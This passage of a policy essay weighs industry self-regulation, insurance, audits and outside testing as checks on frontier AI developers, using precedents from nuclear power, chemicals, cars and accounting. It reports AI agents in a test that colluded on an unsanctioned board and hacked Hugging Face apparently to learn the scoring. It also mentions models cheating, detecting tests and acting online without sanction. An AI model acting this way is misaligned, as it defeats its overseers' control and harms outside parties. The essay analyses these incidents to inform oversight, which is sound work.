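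An accident is often not enough to make producers set safety rules. They seem to respond to public alarm more than to the danger itself. In 1976 an accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, spread dioxin over the surrounding countryside, but American companies did not start anything like Responsible Care for more than ten years. Gunningham cites a count of 17 American accidents between 1964 and 1989 that released chemicals in greater volumes and of higher toxicity than those at Bhopal, but none of them killed thousands of people. The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation but terrified the public, and the utilities founded INPO within nine months.

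### Do outsiders need experience of building the product?

The cases suggest that outsiders need to hire people from the industry for some of the work of setting a safety norm, but not all of it. The work that depends on those hires can't begin until somebody has built the product.

The people who raised the alarm needed expertise, but they had acquired it outside the firms they criticised. Ralph Nader was a lawyer, William Haddon was a physician, and finance professors exposed the Nasdaq dealers.

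Producers mattered more in writing the detailed rules. Haddon's car safety agency borrowed many of its first standards from the industry's engineers, and boiler makers helped write the national boiler code. Courts later wanted the agency to prove that new designs would be practical, which is hard to do without building them.

The insurers' institute avoided much of this difficulty by testing results. It graded how well the car protected the dummy and left Toyota to work out design details, such as how to strengthen a door pillar.

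No such test exists for whether a nuclear plant's managers take small faults seriously. INPO's inspectors had to watch a crew and judge whether it was working well, and people who had run a plant could do that better. INPO could hire or borrow such people, so it did not need to run a reactor itself.

An outside body could hire people the same way, but it would have to make sure they worked for it and not for their old employers. The Boeing employees who checked the company's aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration had the right knowledge, but they still answered to Boeing.

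## Does frontier AI resemble the industries where producers policed themselves?

Frontier AI had an alarming accident in July 2026. By September, its three leading developers were planning a body to write safety standards for the industry, much as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island.

During a cybersecurity test that July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic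 and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached outside systems.

Developers were also worried about the government. In June it had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled the models. OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at officials' request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

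### From a federal plan to a private one

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body similar to FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. The federal government would oversee the body, and AI developers would provide most of its funding. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later a condition of deploying a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

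Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's unnamed sources. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration, unnamed sources told The Information, a technology news site. The draft stalled after public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to 李's summary of their account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it did any more.

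The three companies had already been talking, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the joint work on 15 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies planned to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

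According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting accidents. It would also accredit independent auditors and spell out how developers should keep their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

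The group had considered well-known outsiders for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though it had not approached everyone on its list. It had not settled who could join or which models would count as "frontier". *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had also not set out how the Authority would enforce its rules. This gap matters most because Responsible Care also had detailed codes and almost no penalties.

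On 29 September Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the accord made self-regulation Washington's response to the recent safety failures. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that produced many false pollution reports in Gujarat.

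Developers have continued to make voluntary promises. In December several of them, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, accepted ten principles for responsible development after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an earlier industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has published technical reports on subjects such as safety frameworks and tests for dangerous capabilities. It and several charities set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

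The Forum therefore does part of INPO's job, since it helps companies learn from one another, but it does not inspect or grade its members. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the new Authority too. According to 李, this person thought companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution to answer public concern without solving the problem.

Simpson and colleagues were more hopeful about bodies like the Forum, because such bodies can draw on developers' expertise and resources. They took four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and used them to make five recommendations for industry bodies and two for national regulators. But they chose two industries in which voluntary bodies had helped, so their study cannot show how often such bodies fail. The chemical industry would have been a less encouraging precedent. Whether a voluntary body can help in AI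 as INPO did in nuclear power depends on how many of INPO's advantages the AI industry shares.

### Three rivals

INPO monitored 26 utilities in 2011, while only three companies are planning the Authority. Three companies should find it easier to reach an agreement and notice when one of them breaks it. But such a small body may find it hard to discipline a member. INPO could have carried on without one utility, but if OpenAI left a body of three, Google and Anthropic might see little reason to obey rules that a major rival ignored.

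The utilities also seldom competed, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and talking of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive was calling for slower development. He does not think the industry can be trusted to restrain itself.

Suppose a new model would earn its developer an extra $500 million a month. A 30-day review before release would cost the developer that much, and more if customers moved to a rival that skipped the review. The Authority would have to make skipping the review cost more than $500 million. INPO could rely partly on embarrassing chief executives because a utility that took time to retrain its operators did not lose customers to a neighboring utility.

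### Do AI developers share a reputation?

Politicians seem to treat developers somewhat as a group. Nvidia, best known for its chips, signed the same accord as OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. If Congress responds to the next accident with strict rules for every developer, careful developers have reason to worry about careless ones.

However, Anthropic hopes that people will notice the differences between developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a safer practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says these companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

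That anecdote comes from someone whose company benefits from it, but it is plausible. It also conflicts with the mechanism behind INPO, which relied on the public seeing all nuclear operators as alike. A developer that attracts customers by looking safer than its rivals may gain when one of them has an accident, so it has less reason to help them avoid one. Both mechanisms could still work at once, because a frightened legislature may treat all developers alike even if recruits compare them closely.

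Researchers could test this by measuring whether an accident at one developer lowers the share prices of the others, as Barnett and King did for chemical companies. That would be difficult for now because OpenAI is still private, and Google's and Meta's share prices depend on much more than AI.

AI developers also don't share liability for a very costly accident, as reactor operators do. California has sued OpenAI over the break-in, but Google and Anthropic would not have to pay if OpenAI lost. This difference may matter less than it seems, since shared liability did little to make reactor operators police one another before Three Mile Island.

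### The regulator behind the body

INPO has the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it, and FINRA has the SEC. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to copy FINRA without the supervisor.

Federal oversight of AI is mostly voluntary. In May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the White House and the largest developers discussed a framework for vetting models. The White House planned to keep the details secret from all but a select group of companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy about this.

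The government can still hurt a developer badly, as it did when it restricted access to Anthropic's models in June. Fear of similar action gives companies a reason to regulate themselves. But a threat works best when companies know how to avoid it, and Anthropic and OpenAI thought the government's demands that summer were out of proportion to the problems officials had found.

State law is more predictable. Since January, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). An industry body can build on these requirements, but the power to make a company publish its framework is much weaker than the power to close a reactor.

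### What would the Authority measure?

Nuclear operators could compare plants by counting emergency shutdowns, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, models soon score so well on many tests that the results no longer separate them. Test results also have uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate can go out of date when a developer changes the model.

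Outside testers can still find specific faults. Gadinis notes that Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, and that METR spent a month with unreleased models at four developers. But the Authority would also have to decide how serious a fault must be before a company should delay a model. If it set no limit in advance, three competing companies would have to argue about the limit each time one of them had a product ready to sell.

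INPO's inspectors also relied on judgement, so the plan could still work without a perfect measure. But they had the advantage of seeing similar machines at dozens of sites, where people did much the same work. An AI inspector would see only a few developers, whose models and methods change every few months.

### Developers outside the body

Some start-ups building reactors have not joined INPO, but they still need US government permission to operate. Outsiders are a bigger problem for the Authority. 李 reports that the Authority would not initially assess Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although they might have to meet its standards later if their models became capable enough.

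American developers also risk losing ground to foreign competitors if they slow down. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American systems and contributed to a fall in AI-related shares. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots" with proposals such as government approval of models, according to Claims Journal.

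Hassabis's original proposal dealt with part of this problem. If the United States required companies by law to pass the tests before deploying a model there, a Chinese company that wanted American customers would have to pass them too. The law would work less well against open-weight models, because people could keep copies that no regulator could recall. The Authority can do even less, since without a law it cannot stop a company that never joined.

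### A cartel?

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but said the dispute was "over who writes them", who could take part and whose interests the rules protected, The Straits Times reported.

Cohere competes with the companies it accuses and might gain from weaker rules. But even rules written in good faith can favour large companies. A review that cost $20 million would take 0.04 percent of a company's yearly revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, and 10 percent if it were $200 million. A body run by the largest developers would have little financial reason to make the review cheaper.

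American courts have seen producers misuse safety rules before. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable under antitrust law for an abuse of its boiler code. Volunteers on one of its committees, including an executive of a leading manufacturer, had helped produce a letter that made a competitor's safety device look dangerous. Four years earlier, the Court had rejected a society of engineers' argument that it should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings.

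Under these cases, competitors can still usually write technical standards together if the process is fair. An agreement to delay new models or limit training would be legally riskier, because it would reduce what customers could buy. Brokers have some protection from antitrust law because the SEC supervises their rules, which is partly why the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix commissions in 1975. The three developers left the government out, which may have made it legally harder to coordinate the kind of slowdown Hassabis proposed. The White House accord encourages companies to set standards together, but a president cannot exempt them from antitrust law without Congress.

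Meta and Nvidia reportedly objected to a regulator, yet both signed the accord. This makes sense if they mainly opposed enforcement, since the accord has none. Nvidia sells the chips developers use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Huang's public objection was that predictions of AI destroying humanity are "not grounded on science".

### A self-regulator or a federal agency?

Gadinis, a law professor, argues against a federal AI agency because the president could control it. He writes that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. An official who approved or blocked models could then lose the job for displeasing the president. The government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer makes this a reasonable concern.

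Gadinis would prefer an independent board to write standards and separate auditors to check that developers follow them. His model is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

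Accounting is a good precedent for a board that the industry does not run, but does not show that the industry would create one voluntarily. The accountants reformed their standards body under pressure from a government agency, and governments made companies use the standards.

Christopher Covino, writing for the think tank CEPA, argued that the American electricity grid offers a way to combine the two. The industry had run a voluntary reliability council since the 1960s. In 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that grid operators had broken several of the council's standards. Congress then let the industry's body write and enforce compulsory standards, subject to a federal commission's approval. Covino thought that the Frontier Model Forum could develop in a similar way, and that Republicans would accept this more readily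 than a new agency. It would be discouraging if Congress again waited for a major disaster before making AI companies' standards binding.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three former government officials and policy researchers, accepts that a body like FINRA could work but sees five problems:

- The companies' money could influence the body. Even a public majority on the board, which FINRA has, may not prevent this, because public members can develop conflicts of interest of their own.
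- A body that tested every leading model before release would hold valuable national secrets and become a target for spies.
- Other countries might not trust an American body that the industry paid for. The public might not trust one that ignored concerns such as jobs and privacy.
- Developers decide what evaluators can see, usually for one release at a time, and employ many of the people able to do the testing.
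- Nobody has a settled way to measure how safe a frontier model is.

The article recommends funding different jobs separately. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the standards that define a safe model. This would reduce the kind of conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before 2008. The Authority could adopt this arrangement only if someone else agreed to pay for writing the standards, and evaluators still would have no right to enter a company that refused them access.

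### Amodei's plan for legal requirements

In a November 2026 essay, Amodei proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposes a general pause because he thinks AI can be built safely and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

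The testing principle goes furthest beyond the Authority's plan. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could then block a training run as well as a release (Parekh 2026, *AI*). It could also stop a developer whose models reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. Amodei wants a defined legal process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily. Developers would have to assess models used only inside the company, because these can also go wrong or be stolen.

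The evaluators inside companies would have access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do. Anthropic has already begun working with evaluators this way. When Amodei first made the comparison in September, Karpf (2026) objected to it in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank examiners are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. The November plan partly answers this objection by adding a government power to block models, but Congress would have to create that power.

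The speed limit would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. A company that waits alone risks falling behind, so it makes sense for Anthropic to accept a short wait voluntarily and ask for a law that requires a longer one for every developer.

| Plan | Who would supervise developers | Power to stop a model |
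|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Yes, once its tests became compulsory |
| Standards Authority, as reported | The industry's own body | Undecided |
| White House accord | Company boards and outside auditors | None beyond the company's own |
| Amodei's legislation | Government agencies and licensed testers | Yes, including during training |

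OpenAI published its own essay on the same day as Amodei's. In it, OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. But OpenAI didn't say who would enforce the limits, according to Parekh. So two companies that are planning a standards body together disagree publicly, or at least differ in what they will say, about whether the government should be able to stop them.

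*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic is one of the leading developers and could probably afford to comply more easily than a small competitor. But Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules, which a company seeking only protection from competitors would have little reason to request. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and some senators are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, though Trump could veto it.

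## Can insurers, testers and campaigners do for AI what they did elsewhere?

Amodei's proposals need an act of Congress, but insurers, testers, security researchers and state officials can act without one. Outsiders changed boilers, cars and software when they could examine the product and count the losses, and when somebody with power over the producer acted on their findings.

### Insurers want to leave AI out

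Fire insurers began testing electrical goods because they were already paying for electrical fires, but many insurers today would rather not pay for AI's mistakes. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

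One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

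Insurers find AI risks hard to price partly because losses vary so much. False information from a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Thousands of businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. City fire insurers had a similar problem when a single fire burned a whole district.

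The developers themselves have little insurance for their size. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks by October 2025, although Semafor noted that accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic told investors a year later that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*).

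A few specialists sell AI insurance, with coverage limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Since 2018 the reinsurer Munich Re has sold policies that pay out when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Accuracy on a narrow task is easy to measure, unlike the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

### A mutual for AI developers

Trout thinks insurance could still discipline frontier developers if the government made them buy the right kind. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain from such a policy, though he says the company did not fund his research.

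Ordinary insurance policies probably cover most of the small harms AI has caused so far. But they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so insurers have no reason to check whether developers guard against them.

Trout would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use a "captive", an insurer they own, because a captive has little reason to be stricter than its parent. After talking to insurers, he expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to refuse to offer much more than $500 million. Even at 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year.

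Insurers probably wouldn't offer that much, so Trout wants developers to form a mutual, as nuclear utilities did with NEIL. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurers to pool the risk at a higher price. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members and return unspent premiums to them. It would also give developers a financial stake in preventing one another's accidents, which they mostly lack now.

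A mutual with so few members would not spread losses very far. If four developers shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay $500 million, including the one that caused it. Each would therefore have a strong reason to inspect the others. But Google's engineers would have to examine OpenAI's unreleased models, and OpenAI might reasonably fear that they would learn about more than its safety record.

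The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company, and Google or Microsoft could pay that themselves. He thought in 2025 that such a bill would probably bankrupt many smaller developers, though possibly not Anthropic. Anthropic has since sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). For the richest developers, his case for compulsory insurance therefore depends more on other reasons for carelessness, such as competition for customers and founders' overconfidence.

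Insurance also depends on liability law, because a company that does not have to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it. For this reason, a comment in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned that insurance probably won't work without liability.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand insurance against data breaches and hacking. Officials hoped insurers would learn which precautions worked and charge less to companies that took them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that it did little to improve security.

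Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. A company could answer in good faith that its staff needed a second proof of identity to log in, forgetting that some old accounts did not require one. Finding such gaps took expensive technical work. Most insurers therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security usually paid the same.

Insurers also lacked good data because victims hid many attacks and hackers changed their methods. Some insurers may have avoided recording details that could help someone sue their customers. A surge in ransom attacks in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry and forced it to raise premiums sharply.

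Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do no better with AI, because it changes faster and is harder to inspect. They want the government to now require audits, tests and reports of harm. Congress did not pass a law requiring reports of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the meeting.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make two-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be right, because an insurer can demand one well-known precaution without being able to judge a company's overall security.

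Trout similarly replies that insurers that can't price a developer's safety can still refuse to cover the developer until it adopts particular protections. Premiums based on size would also make rapid expansion more expensive, which helps if competition is pushing developers to release models too widely. But a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

The history of cyber insurance is stronger evidence against ordinary AI insurance than against Trout's mutual. An insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to send engineers to each one, but an insurer with four very large customers probably can. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to reactors, but nobody has tried this with AI.

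### Two standards for AI products

AIUC has revived Hartford's combination of inspection and insurance. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers areas including security, reliability and data privacy. Companies can seek certification under it and buy insurance from AIUC. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, argues that insurance can make AI safer, as it did for buildings in Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia. One founder sits on METR's board and the other used to work at Anthropic, so AIUC is not entirely separate from the people it might inspect.

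UL Solutions, the business that grew out of William Merrill's laboratory, has a standard, UL 3115, for products that contain AI. Its mark could help buyers who can't judge such a product themselves, much as the original label helped people choose a safe plug.

Both standards are too new for anyone to have shown that certified products cause less harm. They also mainly cover products that businesses sell or use, so a company's customer service agent could pass every test while the developer of the underlying model ran a dangerous experiment on an unreleased successor.

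### Testing a model from outside

Car insurers could buy any car from a dealer and crash it. Testers can likewise pay for access to most leading AI models and try to make them misbehave, and testing a model doesn't destroy it.

Testers could publish their results as safety ratings, such as how often each model cheats on its tasks. Even a low rate could matter to a buyer, because an agent that cheated in 1 percent of runs would cheat about 10,000 times in a million runs.

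Businesses have good reason to avoid an agent that pretends to have finished its work, so ratings of how often agents cheat could put pressure on developers, as crash ratings did on carmakers. Businesses have less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. Developers may also train their models to do well in the published tests without making them more honest elsewhere, as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS tested.

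Outsiders can also inspect a car more closely than a model. When the Toyota RAV4 did badly in a passenger-side crash test, engineers could remove the bumper cover and look at the structure. Someone who pays to use a model sees only its answers. A developer can also change a model overnight, whereas a carmaker can't change a car that insurers have already bought. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an assessment's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

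Public testers can't reach models that a company keeps for itself, either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were part of an internal test, and OpenAI had switched off their safeguards. A tester with an ordinary account could not have run that test. Developers may also use their best models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*.

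Open-weight models are closer to cars in this respect. Testers can examine a model's internal workings and run it as often as they like, and the developer cannot alter their copy.

### Reporting flaws in models

Security researchers spent decades working out how to report software flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and others, proposes a similar system for AI. It calls for a standard report form, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and protect researchers who follow the rules, and a way to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects.

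The last proposal matters because a phrase that gets around one model's safeguards may work on several others. A researcher who reports it only to OpenAI could leave Google's and Anthropic's users exposed. CERT coordinated such reports for software companies.

Researchers also need protection from the companies whose models they test. A developer may forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, which lets it close the account of someone who was trying to help. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for testers who follow good practice, without shielding them from responsibility for real harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to sue people who follow their rules when reporting security flaws, and both have paid people to look for ways around their safeguards against the use of their models for biological weapons. But a company that runs such a programme can choose who takes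 part and require them to keep their findings secret.

Developers can fix some AI flaws faster than software companies could fix theirs. When Microsoft issued a patch, many customers didn't install it, but a developer that improves a filter on its own servers protects everyone who uses the model through them. That makes a short deadline for publishing a flaw more reasonable. A short deadline would not help with an open-weight model, because people could keep running the old copy, and it would help little with a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, such as a tendency to deceive.

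### Auditors inside the company

Auditors could see much of what public testers can't. Brundage and colleagues want them to examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it and how the company divides its computing power. The auditors would also read records of safety decisions and interview staff. The company might show the most sensitive material to only some of them, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

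Their paper describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

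If the best current audits reach only the first level, a reader who sees a published statement that an outsider has tested a model still knows little about whether the company withheld something important. The levels would at least let the reader tell a brief test from a thorough inspection. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, AIUC and UL Solutions, which would get more work if the paper's recommendations were adopted, but they also know best what current auditors can't see.

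The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, and for limits on staff moving between developers and auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that such checks are worth having. Governments could refuse to buy models from unaudited companies, so that somebody would act on the result.

Mitch and colleagues compared four ways to make developers secure their models against threats such as theft:

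| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | Low |
| Conditions for selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These are judgements based on case studies and interviews, not measurements. Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous the models are. They think strict government rules may be justified if the models could cause a catastrophe.

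### Courts and state laws

The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Hugging Face might struggle to put the same pressure on OpenAI. The two companies had no contract, CSIS points out, and OpenAI has not agreed to Hugging Face's request for a full record of what the agents did and $100 million of computing power for community defences.

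A court could set a safety norm even if most developers ignored it. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat had no working radio. Other tugs often lacked one too, but the court still found that the tug's owner had fallen short of its duty, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a judge could find that OpenAI should have isolated its agents better even if its rivals were no more careful. Courts could also give voluntary standards legal force by using them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

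But lawsuits are slow, and developers release new models every few months. OpenAI could also settle before a court decides what precautions it should have taken.

Campaign groups such as Encode backed California's 2025 law on frontier AI. METR, then under a different name, helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders contributed even to the best-known norm adopted by a developer.

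The California law does not focus on making developers pay for harm, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every ten minutes.

### Learning before the first catastrophe

Boiler inspectors, crash researchers and fire insurers all learned from accidents that other people had survived. A very capable AI might cause a first catastrophe so large that nobody could use the lesson. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning was not a forecast. But insurance could not compensate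 anyone for human extinction.

A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety. Suppose five developers each go three years without a catastrophe. If each had an 18 percent chance of causing one each year, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 15 developer-years safely. The record therefore can't rule out a very high risk, and it is even weaker evidence about next year's models, which may be more dangerous.

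One reply is to count near misses, as airlines do. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Testers can already try to reduce that rate. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's confidential reporting system. Courts could also punish near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a developer, the threat of paying compensation gives the developer no reason to prevent an even bigger one. The article suggests letting courts add punitive damages after a smaller accident that exposed people to a much greater danger. Near misses are less useful if the most dangerous models are also the best at hiding what they do.

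Simulated tests don't require an accident. Insurers already simulate disasters to price cover for nuclear accidents and terrorism, for which they have few past losses. Trout found that insurers do fairly well with dangers they have thought of and badly with those they have not, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, which governments did not foresee either. AI tests have a further weakness that crash tests lack, because an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave better as a result.

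A developer could also be required to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries have long used safety cases, and Kierans and colleagues cite recent work on adapting them to AI. The developer has to explain why a catastrophe is unlikely, so outsiders don't have to wait for a catastrophe to show that the system is dangerous.

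But a safety case can be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found its safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe. Someone outside the company has to be able to reject a bad safety case, and no American law yet requires frontier developers to submit safety cases.
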